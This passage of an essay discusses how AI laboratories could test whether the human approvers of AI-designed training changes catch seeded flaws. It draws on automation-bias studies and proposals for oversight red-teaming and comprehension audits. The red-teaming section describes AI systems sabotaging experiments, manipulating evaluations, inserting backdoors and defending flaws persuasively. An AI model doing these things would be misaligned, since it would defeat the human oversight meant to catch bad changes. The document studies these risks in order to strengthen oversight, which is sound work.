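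Such a small change in looking seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, although a reader could miss a cancer by skipping one important spot. Looking at less of an image is not necessarily careless. HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography* describes another eye-tracking experiment, in which AI support reduced the area readers examined from 11.1% of the breast to 9.5%, while their overall ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue improved.

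Taib and colleagues also found that readers' rate of correct decisions rose from 21% to 39% for healthy women whose images the AI had wrongly marked. They concluded that people may dismiss an AI's false alarms, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. An AI that wrongly approves training changes might therefore do more harm than one that wrongly objects to them.

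Deference to AI is easiest to see when testers record a person's decision both before and after the AI's advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment of this kind by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists gave their own rating first, they changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (34%).

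People can also recognize a problem and fail to act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* scored residents' classification of a breast image separately from the next step they recommended for the patient. Separate scores can reveal a resident who classifies the image correctly but adopts the AI's wrong plan. The equivalent in a laboratory is an approver who describes the flaw in a comment but approves the change anyway.

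Testers could ask people why they changed their minds, but the answers may be mixed. Residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* gave several reasons for changing a rating, in fairly similar numbers, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than their own judgment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

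A seeded-flaw test could separate the causes by randomly varying the AI's advice and recording what approvers open. Suppose that a laboratory plants 80 flaws. For half of them, the review page shows that an AI reviewer found no problems, and for the other half it shows no AI review. The results might look like this:

| | With the AI reviewer's approval | Without an AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 20 | 28 |
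| Missed, and the approver never opened the code | 14 | 6 |
| Missed, although the approver opened the code | 6 | 6 |

Approvers missed eight more flaws when they saw the AI reviewer's approval. Misses after opening the code did not increase, so people seem to have skipped the code because they saw the approval. If the extra misses had come after people opened the code, they would more likely have read it and then deferred to the AI reviewer. With 40 flaws in each group, the difference could be due to chance, so a laboratory would need to combine several tests before acting on it.

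The six misses at the bottom right need a further check, because those approvers opened the code and had no AI review to defer to. Testers could show them the relevant lines after the test and ask what might go wrong. Approvers who still saw no problem would probably lack the necessary knowledge, while any who recognized the flaw immediately may have read too quickly or trusted the proposing agent's summary.

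### Attempts to reduce deference

Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists in one session that the hospital would save the AI's result, and in another that the hospital would delete it. The rate of unnecessary follow-up scans for the eight healthy patients rose from 80.5% when the result would be deleted to 86.0% when it would be saved. The rate of missed cancers also rose, from 26.7% to 33.0%, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people hesitate to contradict an AI when their disagreement will be on record, though nobody in the experiment faced real legal consequences.

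Dratsch has suggested that making people feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. This is compatible with Bernstein and colleagues' result if the effect depends on the kind of accountability. A record of only disagreements with the AI, such as the log of overrides that the ICO expects, may make agreeing feel safer. A laboratory that kept such a log could also require reviewers to justify approving a change as fully as rejecting one.

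Changing the interface had larger effects in some experiments. When Bernstein and colleagues' supposed AI drew a box around each suspicious area, the share of cancers that radiologists missed fell from 33.0% to 20.7%. The missed cancers had no box, because the AI had called those images normal. The researchers think the boxes on other images may have saved radiologists effort that they could spend on the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice might also have helped.

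Pesapane and colleagues showed radiologists heatmaps, colored overlays that indicate which parts of an image influenced the AI. Radiologists who saw the AI's rating before giving their own followed wrong ratings in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. For those who gave their own rating first, the rate fell from 33.9% to 17.2%. The heatmaps came in the last of three sessions, so practice could again explain part of the improvement.

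Tufano and colleagues propose withholding an AI's review until people have submitted their own. These figures show that radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's gave in to it about as often as those who had not. Recording a first decision may therefore do little to prevent deference, though it helps testers detect it.

Written explanations have a less certain effect. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, while those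 who saw a list of five possible diagnoses gave GPT-4's top-ranked diagnosis 80% of the time.

But GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so the radiologists were not all shown the same errors. When Spitzer and colleagues considered only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. Other research has found that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

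General warnings may not help much. Rigissa Megalokonomou, a researcher on the teacher experiment, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to learn specifically how and when their judgment is likely to fail. Her team is developing a course to teach this but has not yet reported results. Braz and colleagues' code reviewers did much better with a similarly specific instruction to look for security problems.

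### When the AI supplies the evidence

A radiologist can check an AI's advice against an image the AI did not produce, but an approver may have only the proposing agent's account and the results of tests the agent chose and ran. In the earlier example of leaked test data, an approver could read the summary and trial results carefully and find no contradiction between them. A score from an evaluation that shared no bugs with the training data could expose the leak.

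People tend to rely more on automated advice when it is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, so approvers may also defer more than radiologists do. A radiologist can check each step of an AI's reasoning against the scan, but an agent's explanation of its own proposal gives the approver no independent evidence that the explanation is true.

The frequency of wrong advice will probably differ too. The advice was wrong for 13% of Bernstein and colleagues' X-rays, 30% of the altered set in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment and half of the cases for one group of physicians in Pakistan. If a laboratory's AI agents make far fewer mistakes, the prevalence effect suggests that approvers will be less alert than the people in these experiments. But approvers usually have more time than radiologists and may be able to request another trial run.

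The teacher experiment is harder to apply because the AI label had no clear effect on lenient grades. Recommending a flawed training change is more like giving a lenient grade than a harsh one. An AI that calls a cancer normal is a closer parallel. Radiologists missed many more cancers when the AI made this error, both in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment and in Taib and colleagues' study.

A laboratory can test how much its approvers depend on the agent's account by giving two groups of them proposals with the same seeded flaws. One group would also receive results from an evaluation that the agent did not design or run. The other would receive only the agent's results but could request the independent ones. If the first group caught many more flaws and the second rarely requested the independent results, the laboratory should include those results with every proposal.

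## What a catch rate shows about approval of AI-designed training changes

As of early December 2026, no AI laboratory appears to have published a seeded-flaw test of the people who approve its training changes, although some may have run one privately. The closest published experiment is in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a paper mainly about an AI system for scientific research. The researchers put 36 errors into an AI-generated paper and asked eight machine-learning researchers to find them. Four had only the paper and its code, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four could also use AI "audit agents", which search the research record and rerun analyses, and found an average of 3.50 each. Even with the agents, reviewers missed about 90% of the errors on average. But the experiment had only eight reviewers and one paper, and none of the reviewers was deciding whether a training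 change should go ahead.

A laboratory that tested its approvers would therefore have little to compare their catch rate with. It would have to judge what the rate meant from the flaws it had planted.

### Low, middling and high catch rates

Suppose testers plant 20 easy flaws, such as the plus sign that rewards longer repairs, and approvers catch 4. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 6% to 44%, so the approvers probably miss more than half of the flaws that are visible in a single line of code. If experts had confirmed the flaws beforehand and the approvers had the code in front of them, their approval is nominal, because it gives the laboratory little reason to think they would refuse a bad change. The automated checks may still keep training safe, in which case the laboratory should credit the checks for that safety rather than the approvers.

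Approvers with a low catch rate may sincerely believe that they check carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible sign of failure. They were often highly confident when they missed these defects. They ran generic checks, didn't produce evidence that would have exposed the defect, or misread the evidence they had. If approvers have a low catch rate, a survey in which they describe their reviews as thorough is therefore weak evidence that the reviews work.

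A middling rate, such as 30 of 40 flaws (75%), shows that approvers are reading the proposals and can often recognize a bad one. It is much weaker evidence of how many real flaws get through. Suppose 20 of the year's real proposals are flawed. If approvers catch real flaws as often as planted ones, 5 get through, but if they catch them only half as often, 12 or 13 do. The test result is the same in both cases, so the laboratory shouldn't rely on approval alone for a change that would be hard to undo. The catch rate for each class of flaw is more useful than the average. If approvers catch 9 of 10 data leaks but 4 of 10 flawed reward rules, their approval is a reasonable safeguard against leaks but a poor one against flawed reward rules.

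If approvers catch 39 of 40 flaws, the interval runs from 87% to almost 100%. As long as they also approve most of the controls, the laboratory can conclude that they pay attention and can recognize the kinds of flaw that the testers planted, but not that they would recognize a flaw nobody had thought of.

### From planted flaws to real ones

Better testing can only partly remove this limitation. Testers plant flaws they can imagine and discard any that experts cannot find from the evidence. Discarding those flaws is fair to the approvers, but it excludes the flaws that no person would recognize, so they can never lower the catch rate.

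AI systems may produce many such flaws without trying to deceive anyone, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is about AI systems that do alignment research, which aims to make AI behave as intended. It argues that training AI systems partly on human approval discourages the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't, so the remaining errors are mostly the kind reviewers are worst at catching.

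AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them. An agent might write a test of whether a model is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals, and save it as `scheming_test.py`. The file name could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could check every line of the code without considering the file name. Bowkis and colleagues also expect that some AI-generated research will eventually depend on arguments that people can't follow.

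Their paper is an argument rather than a measurement, and it acknowledges that many current AI errors are relatively easy to catch. Testers can also plant an odd mistake like the file name once someone has described it, but they will always be somewhat behind the newest kinds of error.

A defender of seeded-flaw tests could reply that a test can be decisive without covering unknown flaws. If approvers miss a reversed sign, the laboratory has no reason to trust them to catch subtler flaws. Grading the seeded flaws by difficulty also shows where approvers become less reliable. If they catch 18 of 20 easy flaws and 12 of 20 hard ones, the laboratory should expect them to do even worse on anything harder, and can require more evidence before they approve such changes.

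This reply is convincing about failed tests. For good scores, it depends on the laboratory knowing how hard its real flaws are to find, and that difficulty can change. If the year's real proposals contained 10 easy and 10 hard flaws, those approvers would miss 5. If the AI agents then improved and 18 of the 20 flaws were hard, the same approvers, with the same test scores, would miss about 7. Testers should therefore keep comparing their planted flaws with the real ones that engineers have recently discovered.

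Seeded-flaw tests can also go slightly beyond what experts would recognize by using flaws whose harm was discovered in an experiment. The penalty that Google accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning might be one, if approvers hadn't heard about it. An approver who missed such a flaw would not necessarily have been careless, so the main catch rate should exclude these proposals. But if nearly everyone approved them, the laboratory would know that reading a proposal for that kind of change is not enough and that the change needs a trial run.

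### What a second approver adds

If two approvers each catch 75% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, the second should catch three quarters of the 5 real flaws that the first misses, leaving about 1. This estimate is too optimistic because some flaws are hard for everyone to catch. The table divides the 20 real flaws equally among the four classes in the test and assumes that approvers catch real flaws in each class at the same rate as planted ones.

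| Class of flaw | Catch rate | Real flaws | Get past one approver | Get past two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked test data | 90% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Coding error | 90% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Misleading summary | 80% | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Flawed reward rule | 40% | 5 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Total | 75% | 20 | 5 | 2.1 |

The second approver stops about 3 of the 5 flaws instead of nearly 4, and most of the remaining flaws are in reward rules. If the second approver specialized in rewards and caught 90% of the flawed rules, the number of remaining flaws would fall to 0.6. A laboratory may therefore gain more by choosing a second approver with different knowledge than by adding another approver.

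Even these figures assume that misses are unrelated within each class. Two people who read the same misleading summary may both believe it, and each may leave the code for the other to check.

AI reviewers seem to share some of people's blind spots too. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people found before merging a change, but 64.2% of those people found only afterwards. The two rates should be similar if human and AI misses were unrelated. However, bugs that surface late may also differ in other ways. Asking the same AI to review a change again may not help, as Claude's repeated misses in Zietsman's *The Specification as Quality Gate* showed.

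Testers can measure how much two approvers' misses overlap by giving both the same planted flaws and not letting them confer. If each misses 10 of 40 flaws and the misses are unrelated, 2 or 3 flaws should get past both. If 6 get past both, the second approval adds less than you would expect from the individual catch rates.

### What the person adds to an AI review

Approvers increasingly start from an AI system's review, so a catch rate for the two together may mostly reflect the AI's performance. Chan and colleagues propose comparing people alone, AI alone and teams of both on AI research tasks. If a team does better than the AI alone, that is evidence that oversight helps, but only when the person's role is mainly to oversee the AI rather than to do a share of the work.

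A laboratory could run this comparison with seeded flaws. In the hypothetical results below, testers gave the same 40 flaws and 40 controls to an AI reviewer, to approvers who did not see the AI's review, and to other approvers who could see it.

| | Flaws caught | Controls wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 32 | 12 |
| Approvers alone | 24 | 6 |
| Approvers with the AI's review | 33 | 8 |

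The laboratory could truthfully report that its approvers caught 83% of the flaws, but the AI would have caught 80% without them. Testers should look at the individual flaws to see what the approvers did. Here the approvers might have found 3 of the 8 flaws that the AI missed and dismissed 2 of its 32 correct objections, a net gain of one flaw caught. Approvers working alone caught 60% of the flaws, so one might expect them to find about 5 of those 8. Seeing the AI's review may have led them to search less, though with only 8 flaws the difference could be chance. The approvers also did useful work that the catch rate doesn't measure, cutting the false alarms from 12 to 8.

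With some AI reviewers, the approver would mostly be handling false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) describes AI agents that analyze X-ray data and write the software they need. Zhou planted 65 defects in that kind of software. Automatic checks stopped 18, and an AI reviewer caught 46 of the other 47. But the reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 sound controls (58%).

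At that rate, the AI reviewer would flag about 1,100 of the roughly 1,900 sound proposals in the 2,000-proposal example. An approver who overrules 1,100 mistaken flags in a year may overrule a correct one out of habit. Testers should therefore include some seeded flaws that the reviewer has flagged, and count how often approvers approve them anyway.

Records of ordinary work can show part of what a person contributes without planted flaws. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces who introduced and who caught each error when a person and several AI agents ran three experiments together. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. These low shares don't prove that the person was careless, because another agent may have caught an error first. Such records also leave out errors that nobody noticed, which a seeded-flaw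 test can count.

The large benefit from audit agents in *DiscoveryAgent* is hard to divide in the same way. In a separate automated test, the agents identified corrupted claims with an F1 score of 0.965, where 1 means no misses or false alarms. The agents may therefore account for much of the difference between the two groups of researchers.

### How people could game the test

Approvers who have taken several tests learn which flaws testers tend to plant. Suppose their catch rate on the four familiar classes rises from 75% to 90% in the second year, but they catch only 4 of 10 flaws from a new class. The improvement probably came from practice with the familiar classes, so testers should keep some classes in reserve and retire each flaw once they have revealed it.

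Approvers can raise their catch rate simply by rejecting more proposals, whether flawed or sound. If approvers who caught 30 of 40 flaws and rejected 12 of 40 sound controls began catching 36 flaws and rejecting 24 controls, their catch rate would rise from 75% to 90%. But d′, the measure of how well they tell flawed proposals from sound ones, would fall from 1.20 to 1.03.

Some rejection of sound work is normal. LeadDev, a site for software managers, describes a METR study that included human-written code changes known to be good in a blind review. The reviewers approved only 68% of them. A false-alarm rate of about 30% therefore doesn't by itself suggest gaming, but a jump from 30% to 60% after the laboratory starts rewarding catches would.

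Rejecting a proposal causes little delay if an AI agent can revise it within minutes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a code change at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. An approver who rejects a flawed reward rule over its variable names may soon receive the same rule with better names. This is another reason not to count a rejection as a catch if it was unrelated to the planted flaw. Testers could revise some planted proposals, fixing only what the approver complained about, and enter the new versions in the register to see whether the flaw gets through on the second attempt.

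Managers can also improve the score by changing which proposals reach an approver. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) explain in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that a classifier at Anthropic determines whether a change to Claude Code needs approval from nobody, one person or two. The team aims for most changes to need approval from at most one person, who can be the change's author. Matching attention to risk is sensible when there are so many changes, and the policy covers product code rather than training. But if a laboratory handled training changes this way, its approvers could catch 95% of the flaws in the changes they reviewed while most flawed changes never reached them. Testers should plant some flaws before the classifier sorts the changes, and publish the share of training changes that take effect without human approval.

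### Oversight red-teaming and effectiveness retrospectives

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed two other ways to measure whether oversight of AI research works. In one, called oversight red-teaming, a laboratory instructs an AI system to subvert its research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment, manipulating evaluation results or inserting a backdoor (a hidden way to make software misbehave). The AI works in an isolated copy of the laboratory's research environment, where software logs each attempt and whether oversight detected it. The laboratory then reports the percentage detected, overall and for each type of task.

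A seeded flaw resembles an honest mistake, so catching one is a different test from overseeing an AI that is trying to cause harm. Such an AI could spread a flaw across several changes, defend it persuasively, or do something that never appears in a proposal. It might also come up with flaws that human testers wouldn't.

The results don't show how often an AI would attempt any of this without instructions. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that an isolated environment is less realistic. Bodkin and colleagues object that the proposal emphasizes automated oversight rather than people's understanding. Software alone could detect 90% of the attempts, so a laboratory would need to count separately the ones that people caught.

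The other proposal, the oversight effectiveness retrospective, uses real defects. A laboratory takes random samples of AI-generated work, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and monitoring logs from training runs. For each item, it records the kind of human review, how much AI helped and any defects found. For each defect, it records the severity and whether someone found it during review, after review but before use, or later. The laboratory then reports how common defects are and how long they take to find, by severity and level of review. If closely reviewed work had as many defects found late as similar work that got only a quick look, the close reviews would seem to achieve little.

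Retrospectives examine real flaws, so they don't depend on whether planted flaws are realistic, but they miss any defect that nobody ever finds. Chan and colleagues add that later checks may be better at exposing human errors than AI errors. Random samples also contain few examples when flaws are rare. Suppose that approvers let through 1,300 real training changes in a year, 5 of them flawed. A random sample of 100 would contain no flawed change about 67% of the time. If 12 were flawed, the sample would still contain none about 38% of the time. To find enough flawed changes, the laboratory would have to sample heavily from the riskiest changes or combine several years of data.

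The Claude Code team already uses a simple measure of this kind. It tries to reduce the time people spend on review without increasing incidents or reverts (merged changes that engineers later undo). Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging for a product that employees try before users do and that engineers can repair quickly. But a flawed training change can look like a success, as Google's misapplied penalty did, and then nobody may think to revert it.

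### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed testing people's understanding directly, through a comprehension audit. Independent experts choose and study a completed piece of work, such as a new dataset or a change to a training recipe. They then question the people responsible at short notice, for perhaps ninety minutes. Those people may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

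Contributors need to understand the design, the code's behavior and the process they followed thoroughly, and to know the findings and analysis well. They don't have to explain a model's internals beyond what the field understands. They can divide this knowledge among themselves, but at least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect.

This standard may be compatible with current practice at Anthropic. According to InfoQ, Anthropic said in an account of its code review that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the Claude Code codebase. But an audit covers one piece of work at a time, and people can pool their knowledge. The team would fail only if the work had an important part that nobody on the team could explain.

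Auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. A conditional pass means the gaps are in less critical areas and the team must close them by a deadline. A single critical gap or a general pattern of poor understanding is enough to fail. The laboratory must then pause the release or internal use of any system that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem.

An audit can reveal reasoning that a seeded-flaw test can't. An auditor reviewing the proposal to ignore unfinished tests could ask the approver what would happen to the reward if the model made a difficult test hang. The answer would show whether the approver had considered the risk, and perhaps judged it small, or didn't understand the rule. Auditors can ask such questions about any real change, including a sound one.

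But the proposed grading rules don't count errors of scientific judgment as failures of comprehension. A team could explain every line of a harmful reward rule, argue that it was a good idea, and pass, even though approving it would be a miss in a seeded-flaw test.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits a laboratory would need in order to see at least one failure.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
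|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, the laboratory has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.75^17) of seeing at least one failure in 17 audits. This assumes that auditors choose the work at random and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Even 17 passes wouldn't prove that understanding was good, because at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%.

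Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of 22 audits, in which two auditors grade separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. They estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. In the 2,000-proposal example, approvers would spend about 40 hours a year on the seeded flaws and controls, plus whatever time the testers needed to write and check them. A laboratory could use the seeded-flaw test, which takes less time, to find the classes of change that approvers handle badly, then audit real changes of that kind to learn why.

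### What an auditor should publish

"Our approvers catch 75% of flaws" would leave out most of what a reader needs. A useful public summary could still be short:

> During the year, testers planted 40 flaws and 40 controls, after the automated checks, among 2,000 training changes. Approvers caught 30 flaws (75%, with a 95% interval of 59% to 87%) and wrongly rejected 12 controls (30%). They caught 9 of 10 data leaks, 9 of 10 coding errors, 8 of 10 misleading summaries and 4 of 10 flawed reward rules. The approvers could see an AI review, which on its own identified 26 of the 40 flaws. Testers excluded one other flaw because its approver was on leave. They withdrew every planted proposal before it could take effect.

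The full report should add the catch rate for each grade of difficulty, who wrote and scored the flaws, when approvers first suspected a test, and what the laboratory redacted. It should also include earlier results, so that the laboratory cannot publish only its good years. Bodkin and colleagues recommend reporting randomly chosen audits separately from those that auditors chose because they suspected a problem. Seeded-flaw results should be separated in the same way, because testers who target a known weakness will get a lower catch rate than testers who spread their flaws evenly.

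Testers can keep the text of each flaw confidential until they retire it. Chan and colleagues consider overall results less sensitive than breakdowns that expose particular weaknesses, and suggest that companies could share some measures only with outside auditors or government officials. If publishing the weak score on reward rules would be risky, the laboratory could publish only the totals and give the breakdown to the auditors or officials.

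### What should follow a failed test

A laboratory should set the pass mark before the test. If it required approvers to catch at least 18 of 20 easy flaws, a team that normally catches 95% would fail about 8% of the time by chance, and a team that normally catches 70% would pass about 4% of the time. A lower mark would be reasonable for hard flaws, which even good approvers often miss.

If the laboratory responds to a failure by repeating the test until the team passes, a pass no longer shows that the team meets the standard. A team that normally catches 80% of easy flaws has a 21% chance of passing once, but a 50% chance of passing at least one of three tests. The laboratory should change something before retesting, use new flaws for the retest, and publish the failed result alongside the new one.

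How a catch rate affects the approval process should depend on what people missed. If approvers caught everything except flawed reward rules, they need a specialist to approve changes to those rules with them. If they did worse on long proposals, the AI agents could submit smaller ones, as long as approvers can still see related changes together. If approvers never opened the code, adding another who doesn't open it either would achieve little.

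If approvers miss easy flaws of every kind, the laboratory has no basis for treating their approval as a safeguard. It should pause the AI-designed changes that depend on that approval, starting with those that would affect a large training run. Small experiments that engineers can discard could continue. After repeated failures of comprehension, Bodkin and colleagues would go further by suspending the unit's authority to release systems and rolling back the affected releases.

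The laboratory should also recheck the training changes that the same people have already approved. Approvers who missed 6 of 10 planted reward flaws have probably let some real ones through. The most urgent changes to recheck are those made to models that are still in use or are helping to train a successor.

A pause would be expensive, so managers would be tempted to call the flaws unfair or the failure a fluke. The laboratory should therefore write the pass mark and the consequences into its safety policy before anyone plants a flaw, and let the outside evaluator decide whether the approvers have passed.
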